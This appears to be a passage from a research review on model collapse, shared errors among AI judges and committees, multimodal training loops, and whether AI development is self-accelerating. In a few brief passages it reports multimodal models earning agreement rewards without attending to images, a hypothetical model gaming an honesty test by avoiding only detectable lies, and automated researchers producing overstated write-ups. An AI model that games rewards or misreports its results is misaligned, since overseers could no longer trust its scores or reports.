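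These results may be compatible. In a calculation, a model can compare two solutions line by line and find the faulty step, which favours the better argument over the more popular one. A model has much less to check in an estimate of the number of piano tuners. Debate is therefore more likely to help on tasks where models recognise good answers more reliably than they produce them.

### Judging other models' outputs

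Shared mistakes do more harm when one model judges another, because the judge will approve any mistake it also makes. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The resulting scores were too high for less accurate models and too low for more accurate ones.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can underestimate the gap between two models. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the judge is right on 80, and each model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of the questions that both get wrong. The weaker model is right on 60 of the judge's 80 and on none of the other 20. It shares the judge's wrong answer on 12 of those 20, so the judge scores it at 72 instead of 60. The stronger model is right on all of the judge's 80 and on 10 more. The judge rejects those 10 right answers but accepts 6 shared mistakes, so it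 scores this model at 86 instead of 90. The measured gap is therefore 14 points, while the real gap is 30. If a trainer used this judge to select answers from the weaker model, a sixth of the selected answers would be mistakes that the judge also makes.

Gorbett and colleagues give a general formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and these errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

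$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the rate at which both judges would accept a false claim if their errors were independent. If each judge accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each judge's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. So replacing a judge with a more independent one may help less than making both judges more accurate.

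In tests on real models, pairs from different families both accepted false claims about as often as pairs from the same family. With one kind of probe, the rate was 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another, it was 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family, even though errors were less correlated between families. The models assessed a fixed list of claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

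Contradictions can expose some shared errors without an answer key. If a model accepts both "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Lyon is south of Marseille", it is wrong about one of them, and if two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake. Using models' written verdicts, Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and counting contradictions could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent. A trainer who used it to select data would therefore remove contradictions but keep consistent errors, and the check would detect fewer errors as the models became more consistent.

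Kohli found that a panel of nine language models was barely more accurate than its best member, because the models often made the same mistakes. The models, from seven families, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent voters. In a simulation of equally accurate models with independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of this gap, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

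The correct label for each pair was the one most of 100 people chose, and they often disagreed, so some of the models' errors are debatable. But even on pairs where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel counted as only 2.7 voters. Classifying sentences is also closer to answering questions than to judging other models' work, so Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where the models had to pick the better of two responses. The panel again counted as two voters, and it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

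A trainer could also keep only such a panel's unanimous verdicts. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Requiring unanimity would discard two thirds of the data but raise the accuracy of the labels from 72% to 91%. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of the labels kept would have been false, but 9.1% were. If the panel stayed the same, it would accept these errors in every later round too, just as the earlier checker always accepted answers in the wrong units.

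### Supplying training data

In the studies of voting and judging, nobody retrained a model on the committee's output. Damian Hodel and Jevin West did this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* to test whether a group of models deteriorates more slowly than a single one. They divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. They ran the experiment separately with OPT-125m, the model Shumailov and colleagues had used, and with GPT-2. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of passages from it. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies for the next round of training, and continued for ten rounds.

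The single model was best at predicting real text in the first round, when it had trained on all of the original text. Its perplexity then rose quickly, as did the pair's. Averaged over the ten rounds, four copies had the lowest perplexity with both OPT-125m and GPT-2. The sixteen copies started badly because each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved, and their perplexity ended close to that of the four copies.

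This improvement fits the earlier arithmetic of pooling, in which models can learn from one another what each learned from its own data. The gain is relative to sixteen poorly trained models, and the models did not discover anything missing from the original text. Hodel and West conclude that diversity slows collapse but does not entirely prevent it.

The best number of copies also depended on the scale of the experiment. It kept rising as the OPT-125m experiment continued to 20 rounds. Sixteen copies did best over ten rounds with a larger version of GPT-2, and the best number fell with more training text. The best number at the scale of current systems therefore can't be inferred from these results.

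Smaller datasets can't fully explain the success of larger groups. Each copy in a larger group has less text, so it takes fewer training steps in each round and may change more slowly. But when Hodel and West retrained a single model on smaller amounts of its own text, its perplexity was similar whatever the amount. They also found that OPT-125m and GPT-2 did better as a pair than two copies of either, which suggests that differences between kinds of model also help.

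Several features of the design limit what the results can show about larger systems. Like Shumailov and colleagues, Hodel and West generated text with beam search and discarded the previous round's text. Every continuation began from a passage of real text, so the loop was not completely closed. Perplexity measures how well the copies preserved the original text, not whether they became better at solving problems.

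Subramaniam and colleagues measured problem-solving, starting with six copies of one model. Three wrote answers, and three criticised and revised them. The copies debated 500 mathematics problems and voted on each answer. Each writer then trained only on its own first answers that matched the winning answer, and each critic only on its own exchanges that ended with it. Because their training data differed, the copies grew more specialised instead of converging on one style. The table gives accuracy on 500 other problems, from the three easiest levels of the MATH dataset.

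| | Phi-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| One model, untrained | 45.6% | 16.6% |
| Debate among untrained copies | 53.4% | 18.2% |
| Debate after one round of training | 58.8% | 22.5% |
| Debate after five rounds of training | 66.0% | 28.2% |

A single model trained instead on the results of the debates performed best after the first round and then got worse, while the specialised copies were still improving after five rounds. The training used no answer key, so this is the best evidence that a group of models can improve by its own judgement, although people wrote the problems.

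The scores measure the whole group of copies, because the copies also debated and voted on the test problems. Subramaniam and colleagues report that, with Phi-3, their method scored 58.8% and one that trained on true answers scored 51.8%, but this compares six debating models with one model working alone.

The committee's vote was still the only training signal, and it would have rewarded any mistake that most of the six copies made. The copies all came from the same model, so they started with the same misconceptions. As with a single model that trains on its own votes, training on some problems may still have changed the majority's answers to others. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later decline, because single models trained on their own votes improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

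A committee of models may be more useful for training if something outside it decides which answers are right. Chen gave 63 hard programming problems to 18 models and ran their programs to see whether they worked. The best model solved 52 problems, and 58 were solved by at least one model. Keeping every program that passed the tests could therefore give a trainer working solutions to six more problems than the best model solved. The best model might also have solved some of those six if given 18 attempts, but Chen didn't test that. No model solved the other five problems, so there would be no working solutions to those to train on.

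## Whether images and other kinds of data supply outside evidence

Language models can't use one another's outputs to correct a mistake they all make, but they might be able to use a picture. If every model describes a skateboard as resting on a ramp, a photograph of it on a metal ledge shows that they are all wrong. Multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, therefore seem to have a source of correction that text-only systems lack.

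Zenil argued that combining models of several data types, such as text and images, prevents collapse only "until the new training data set is exhausted". The proof adds models of other data types to the pool and applies Theorem 8, the result on committees, without using anything specific to images. It therefore leaves out the reason images might seem to supply outside evidence, which is that a learner can compare a picture and a sentence that describe the same thing.

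### Where the picture came from

By the data-processing inequality, a picture that a closed system generates carries no information about the world beyond what the system already contained.

A new photograph escapes this limit because light from the skateboard determined its pixels. A sound recording or a thermometer reading escapes it for a similar reason. A generated picture may look just like a photograph, but if it contradicts a generated caption, the contradiction doesn't show which of them is right.

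When a model writes captions for real photographs, only the photographs are outside evidence, so the value of the pairs depends on whether the next model learns to produce captions or images. Suppose a captioner sees 60 photographs of dogs and 40 of wolves, and labels all the dogs and half the wolves "dog". A new captioner trained on these pairs learns to make the same mistake, because the photographs serve only as prompts. An image generator trained on the same pairs learns from the photographs themselves. If asked for a dog, it will draw a wolf a quarter of the time, but its animals will look real.

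### Retraining a captioner and an image generator

*Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) tested several such arrangements over ten generations. It used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and BLIP-2, which writes captions for images, starting from 1,000 photographs with captions written by people.

When a model retrained alone, one half of each training pair still came from people. Stable Diffusion drew new images for the same human captions, and BLIP-2 wrote new captions for the same photographs. In another arrangement, a frozen model of the other kind relabelled the outputs in every generation. For example, a frozen BLIP-2 wrote a new caption for each image Stable Diffusion drew. Finally, the team retrained both models on the generated pairs in a closed loop. The table shows the distance between generated and real images,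 and the overlap between generated and human captions, after ten generations.

| Arrangement | Image distance (lower is better) | Caption overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One model retrains alone | 253.2 | 0.017 |
| A frozen partner relabels the outputs | 223.1 | 0.032 |
| Both models retrain | 312.5 | 0.009 |

The closed loop did worst. The frozen partner helped because it kept what it had learned from human data, which makes it an outside signal for the model in training. The closed loop also lost the human captions and photographs that a model retraining alone had kept, so the difference between the first and last rows doesn't isolate the effect of retraining a second model. The benefit of relabelling is uncertain for captions, where the error ranges overlap. For images, just putting "#" before every caption lowered the distance to 245.2, so part of the benefit may come from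 giving generated images different labels from real ones.

Mixing in outputs from other frozen models helped more. Adding images from a newer generator, Flux.1, lowered the distance to 194.2, and adding captions from the model MiniCPM raised the overlap to 0.071. Using more computation on each image also slowed the decline. When the team trained Stable Diffusion only on images from its original version, the distance was 242.1, so errors passed from one generation to the next accounted for only about 11 of the 253.2 points.

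Model collapse does not always reduce variety. Stable Diffusion's images lost variety four times as fast as when it trained on real photographs, and the details in their backgrounds vanished. But BLIP-2's captions became more varied, though less grammatical. On the test images, it used about 200 more distinct tokens than a version trained on human captions.

The match between images and captions improved at first, even though quality was falling. Stable Diffusion's images matched their captions better partly because objects that the captions didn't mention disappeared. If the caption is "a cat on a sofa", leaving out the window and the bookshelf makes the image match the caption better but look less like a real room. BLIP-2's captions matched their photographs better for about three generations and then worse. Agreement between two kinds of data is therefore a poor measure of how accurately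 they represent the world.

### The mathematics of a coupled loop

*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a simplified loop of this kind. The text model is a list of texts, such as hashtags, each with a probability. The image model has a separate bell curve of images for each text. In each round, the text model draws *N* texts and the image model draws an image for each. The text model then computes the probability of each text given each image, and averages these over the images to get its new probabilities.

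Let *H* be the text model's diversity, the chance that two texts drawn from it differ. Its expected value in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}[H_{t+1}] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)H_t + \frac{1}{N}\,U_t$$

where *U* is the average chance that two guesses at the text behind an image would differ. If every image clearly identifies its text, *U* is zero, and the text model loses diversity exactly as if it had trained on *N* of its own texts. If the images look the same whatever the text, *U* equals *H* and nothing changes. For two equally likely texts and 100 images a round, diversity falls by 1% a round if the images are unmistakable. It falls by 0.64% if each image identifies its text with 90% confidence.

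The image model can therefore slow the loss of diversity only by being vague. It never corrects the text model, whose expected probabilities stay the same from round to round.

When the image model retrains too, its images for each text grow more alike and so identify the text more clearly. The text model then loses variety faster than it would with a frozen image model. Gao and Li call this mutual acceleration, but under their bound the text model never loses variety faster than one resampling itself. Images of rare subjects lose variety fastest. With the settings of one of their simulations, their formula implies that images lose half their spread in about 630 rounds for a text with a probability of 34%, and in about 110 rounds for a text with a probability of 6%.

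In simulations with 1,000 generated images a round, adding a single image from outside the loop kept variety from vanishing, though the proof requires at least two. More outside images kept the model closer to its original average. The simulated images were points on a plane, and the simulations started with at most five texts, so these numbers don't show how much real data an image generator would need.

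### Drift without retraining

A loop between text and images can drift away from its original subject even when neither model is trained. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to generate an image from a prompt. The captioning model LLaVA then described the image in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. They started from 100 varied prompts and ran each at seven randomness settings, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

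One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. The images turned into people reading in a library and then into a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night. The count of 12 is a rough summary, since some groups are as broad as "sports and action imagery" and the sorting method will divide any collection into groups. But the drift also appeared when the team combined four generators with four captioners. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the description changed at each step, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%.

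The short descriptions probably explain much of the drift. Fifty words can't fully describe a picture, so the generator fills in the rest, usually with what is common in its training data. Prompting LLaVA for "vivid, artistic terms" may also have favoured dramatic scenery.

Both models stayed frozen throughout the experiment, so this was not model collapse. A new prompt about a prime minister would again produce a politician. The experiment shows what training data a closed loop would supply if developers collected its later outputs, but nobody retrained a model on them.

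*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes another loop between images and descriptions that also settled quickly. From the second round on, consecutive images generally had a similarity above 0.75, out of a maximum of 1. But a series can drift far from its starting point even if each image closely resembles the one before it.

### Rewards that a model can earn without looking

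Even a real photograph adds no outside evidence if training doesn't depend on what it shows. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that multimodal models can earn rewards for agreeing with themselves while paying insufficient attention to the image. Chen and colleagues cite this finding but word it more strongly, saying the models can earn these rewards "while ignoring the image".

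One method they criticise is *EvoLMM* (2025), in which a model asks questions about unlabelled images, answers each one several times and earns a reward when its answers agree. If skateboards usually rest on ramps, the model can earn the reward by answering "ramp" every time without checking the image. *EvoLMM* reports gains of 2% to 3% on several models and presents them as evidence of better visual reasoning.

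When Venkatraman and colleagues applied the method to the 2-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, its score on science questions rose from 79.4% to 83.0%. Its score on questions that combine a photograph with general knowledge fell from 40.8% to 38.0%, and its captions for everyday photographs got slightly worse. Captions for the same collection of photographs improved in models with 4 billion parameters or more, and answers to the general-knowledge questions improved in those with 8 billion or more. The team's main measurements of attention compare the original model with one trained by their own method, so the evidence that rewards for agreement cause inattention is indirect.

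A method called VISE rewards the model for relying on the photograph. The model names an object and draws a box around it. A program then flips, crops or slightly rotates the photograph, and the model draws a new box. The reward is larger the closer this box is to where the original should have moved. The program also blurs the area inside the original box, and gives a further reward only if the model reports that the object was visible before the blurring and not afterwards.

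After training on 4,000 unlabelled photographs, the 2-billion-parameter model improved on all twelve question-answering tests. Its captions for everyday photographs rose from 21.5 to 38.4 on one measure of similarity to human captions, but only from 26.3 to 27.4 on another, so part of the larger gain may reflect a change in style. The model also mentioned fewer objects that weren't in the images.

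These rewards can show whether the model uses the image, but not whether it names things correctly. A model that calls a wolf a dog can still earn the full reward by drawing the right box, moving it correctly when the photograph is flipped and reporting that the "dog" has vanished under the blur. Correcting the name would take a human label or some other evidence about the animal.

### Controlling particular faults

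Some researchers reply that image models can train safely on their own outputs if trainers control the faults that build up. Chen and colleagues attribute this view to *Generating on Generated* (2025), by Xulu Zhang and colleagues. The paper names two such faults: images that don't match human perception, and hallucinated details that accumulate.

Hu and colleagues' experiment includes a small example of this kind of control. Stable Diffusion's images became more saturated over the generations, and a classifier labelled more of the people in them as women, even in occupations where the model already drew mostly women. When the team reduced the saturation by hand after each generation, the proportion labelled as women moved back toward the original model's for most occupations.

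The correction worked without new photographs, but it relied on outside information: the team had noticed the shift, suspected saturation and knew which way to adjust it. A program could make the same adjustment automatically, but it would still protect only against a fault that someone had identified. The correction also moved the model back toward its starting point rather than past it, as one would expect from a method that prevents damage.

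A second kind of data, such as images, can improve a model beyond its starting point if the world determined the data's content and training adjusts the model to fit it. The data can correct only errors about what it records. New street photographs may correct a model's errors about where people leave skateboards, but they won't correct a model that gives 7 × 8 as 54. The evidence need not be visual, since a person who had seen a skateboard on a ledge could supply the same correction in a sentence.

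## Whether self-improvement at AI developers is a closed loop

An AI developer could remove people from every step of its research and still receive corrections from outside its models. Suppose a program trains a hundred small models overnight with different settings, measures how well each predicts text it wasn't trained on, and adopts the best settings. Nobody looks at the results, but they can still show that the program's guess about the best settings was wrong. The argument that self-training defeats itself applies to a developer that works without people only if it also lacks this kind of evidence.

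### Autonomy and isolation

A system can run without human intervention and still receive outside signal. Zenil assumed otherwise in an early version of the paper, arguing that people who predict a Singularity imagine systems that need "little to no human or external intervention", and that such autonomy drives the share of outside signal to zero. But the same version counted simulator results and verified outputs as outside signal, so the theorems wouldn't apply to the overnight program even though it would be fully autonomous.

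Conversely, a company could employ hundreds of reviewers and still have a nearly closed loop. If the reviewers read only the model's own summary of each change and approve whatever it recommends, they contribute almost nothing of their own.

In the September revision, Zenil and colleagues distinguish needing fewer people from losing independent evidence. They point out that in self-play, formal mathematics and program optimisation, the share of human-written material can approach zero and the system can still be corrected. In program optimisation, for example, a model rewrites a program, and timing the new version shows whether it runs faster.

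Zenil and colleagues also state that current frontier systems are "no longer purely statistical LLMs". These systems run programs, search documents and use other tools, so a theorem about matching distributions describes at most one part of them. This makes the revised thesis easier to defend but harder to test at AI developers, because developers use outside checks throughout their work and Zenil and colleagues would credit any improvement to those checks.

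The remaining difficulty is that the checks may need to improve too. The rules of chess are enough to determine who won a game, but a system meant to get better at everything would also have to develop new tests. The more of its tests it controlled, the more easily agreement with its own outputs could be counted as progress. Zenil and colleagues give the example of research on an unfamiliar physical process, where the system would have to choose what to measure and which instruments to build, and determine which apparent patterns come from the measurement itself.

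Most published research on self-improvement falls between human review of every change and no human review. According to Chen and colleagues, an automatic signal usually selects the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. Outsiders know only what the leading developers publish about their practice, which may omit the most advanced systems.

### What proposes a change and what judges it

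AI now contributes to AI development in several ways, and only some of them involve training a model on generated text.

| Kind of work | What proposes a change | What judges it | Training on model outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | A model, often at a person's request | Tests, running the program, human reviewers | Only if the code later becomes training data |
| Designing and running training experiments | People and models | Results on data or tasks kept out of training | Not necessarily |
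| Rewriting a system's instructions | A model | New attempts at tasks with outside feedback | No |
| Generating and filtering training data | A model | Filters, running code, tests of the successor | Yes |

AI's share of the work has grown most visibly in coding. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by fall 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

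Neither figure measures the speed of research. A model can increase the amount of code by writing the same function in two places. Even useful code saves only the time that people would have spent writing it. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 73% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.4 times faster.

Writing code does not change the model's parameters, so it cannot cause model collapse by itself. Developers may later train a successor on the code, but by then tests and reviewers will have rejected some of the mistakes.

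In training experiments, the outside signal is the result of each run. That signal weakens if a system uses the same test too often. Suppose an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) tries 100 changes to a training method, none of which has a real effect. If chance typically shifts each benchmark score by one point, the best score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, or about 3.2 points with 1,000 changes. Testing on new questions would show that nothing had improved. But if the agent kept using those questions to choose changes, it would start to select for luck on them as well. Automated research can run many more experiments than people can, so it needs more new tests.

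A system can also improve without any training. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba in which the model stays fixed but rewrites its own instructions, skills and notes. It first studies a collection of documents and sets itself practice tasks. It then attempts training tasks, reads the feedback and edits its instructions. After each edit, it repeats the affected tasks and a sample of those it had already passed, and keeps the edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.

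Zhu and colleagues tested a system on a benchmark of legal work, without guidance from a stronger model or human expert. The share of held-out tasks it passed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. Studying the documents mainly made each attempt more efficient, while learning from feedback let the system complete many more tasks. Because it relied on this feedback, the loop was not closed, although it ran autonomously and the model itself decided which feedback was too noisy to trust. The researchers suggest that the accumulated notes could later serve as training data, but they have not trained a model on them.

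Generating training data is the only kind of work in the table that always involves training on model outputs. In *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind*, Schillings (2026) says the supply of human-written data is dwindling and proposes AlphaZero-style self-play for coding models. Running the programs would supply the outside signal. Schillings also considers writing code comparatively easy for AI, but says software architecture, large codebases and planning are still difficult. Self-play would probably help most with writing code, because a test can show at once whether a function returns the right answer, while a poor architecture may cause trouble only months later.

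Reports of autonomous training often leave unclear whether one model learned from another's text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* repeats the statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and adds that many things still require human supervision. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to requests. Luna learned from Sol's outputs if Sol wrote the training examples, but not if Sol only chose the settings and ran the software.

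### Whether AI development is speeding up

Good's argument requires that AI take part in its own development and that each improvement make further improvements easier. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes the disagreement at that time over the growing use of AI in research. Some observers saw it as a sign that full automation was on the way, while others considered it a mundane extension of existing software tools.

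Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI had automated some components. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

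AI could have contributed to progress even though the trend was steady, because each advance may be harder to find than the last and progress might have slowed without AI's help. But an intelligence explosion would require that help to outweigh the growing difficulty, and the index showed no sign that it did.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, was more optimistic the next month. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that AI now helps researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug successor models. Kavukcuoglu said that people would continue to oversee the loop, and did not claim that it runs on its own.

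The two accounts may be compatible. The company released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and the October report covered only the first. AI could also have helped to turn existing research into products faster without speeding up the research itself. Kavukcuoglu's "recursive self-improvement" includes AI that assists human researchers, which is a much weaker condition than Good's. Both accounts come from the company, but the October report is better evidence on acceleration because it compares progress with an earlier trend, while the interview, as reported, includes no measurement of AI's contribution.

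OpenAI has published figures that do show an acceleration. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports its models' pretraining loss over time on unseen text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts such text after its first stage of training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

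Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown. For example, a model's loss might be 1 bit per token above the lowest possible value, and each doubling of computing power might remove a tenth of the remaining excess. The first doubling would then lower the loss by 0.1 bits, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.081. A developer that doubled its computing power at regular intervals would reduce the loss more and more slowly. The acceleration at OpenAI therefore suggests better methods, better data or much faster growth in computing power.

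The loss figures alone cannot show which of these was responsible, or whether AI discovered any of the better methods. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, but that is a forecast.

The figures are evidence against the idea that leading models are already collapsing, because a collapsing model should get worse at predicting real text, as OPT-125m did. But AI writes much of the code at leading developers, and if the test included such code, the models may have predicted it better partly because similar models wrote it. The figures also don't separate the effects of generated and human text, so they can't show how well a model would do if it trained mostly on its own outputs.

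### Tests of AI as a researcher

Controlled tests can isolate AI's contribution better than company-wide trends can. For example, to test how well a model chooses experiments, a developer could give the model and human experts the same research question and have the same coding agent run all the experiments. Differences in programming skill would then not affect the comparison.

If the best expert needed 100 hours of computing to answer a research question and the model needed 50, the model would have used computing power twice as efficiently. That would show that AI can save computing power when someone has already set the question, but not that AI chooses good questions or that a whole research programme would go twice as fast.

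In a harder test, a model would have to invent a training method as good as a recent human method it had not seen. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60 and the model's method raised it to 52, the model would have achieved a fifth of the human gain. The test would be a weaker measure of invention for later models whose training data described the human method.

Experiments can supply a signal from outside the model, but the model's own account of them is a weaker signal than the measurements and can distort the results. Chen and colleagues observe that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. A developer that relied on an overstated write-up would adopt a method that works less well than it believed, and a successor model trained on the write-up would learn a false claim about which methods work.

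AI has already contributed to its own development on some problems with a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which language models write programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, as examples of systems that discover algorithms useful for building AI.

A measurable target makes this possible because such a system can try many programs and keep those that score best. But a measurable target can also be gamed. If the target were honesty, a model could learn to avoid the kind of lie that a test detects and continue to tell other lies. A good score would therefore be better evidence of honesty if the model also did well on tests that were not used in its training.

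These discoveries and the tests of AI as a researcher are relevant to Good's route to self-improvement, in which a machine gets better at designing machines. They do not show what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs, so they are not evidence for or against the theorems on collapse.

### Judging open-ended research

Much research has no measure of success as simple as a training loss, so someone has to judge whether a proposal is worth pursuing or whether a result answers the original question. Models have done much worse at such judgments than at improving a given measure. SoundnessBench showed that they were overoptimistic. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

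That model would agree with the experts on about six of ten such pairs, and a coin toss would agree on five. With only 92 pairs, this lead is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The labels are experts' opinions, not records of which projects succeeded, so a model could in principle disagree with them and be right. But a developer would need other evidence before trusting such a model to direct research.

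Models can also do the work competently without reaching an acceptable conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate.

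Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research directions into two problems, checking whether a direction has produced good results and deciding what is worth evaluating. Better verifiers would help with the first problem but cannot solve the second, because a verifier can only apply a standard that someone has already chosen. For example, a benchmark can show which of two methods makes fewer arithmetic errors, but not whether a developer should work on arithmetic or on honesty.

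They also cite a finding of "scientific amnesia", in which automated researchers' behaviour improves from one campaign to the next but they accumulate no knowledge of method. Such a system might solve many problems without getting better at choosing the next one. *Recursa* addresses part of this by having the model record which strategies worked and consult those notes when it learns again. But its tasks came with feedback, whereas it may take years to find out whether a new research direction works.
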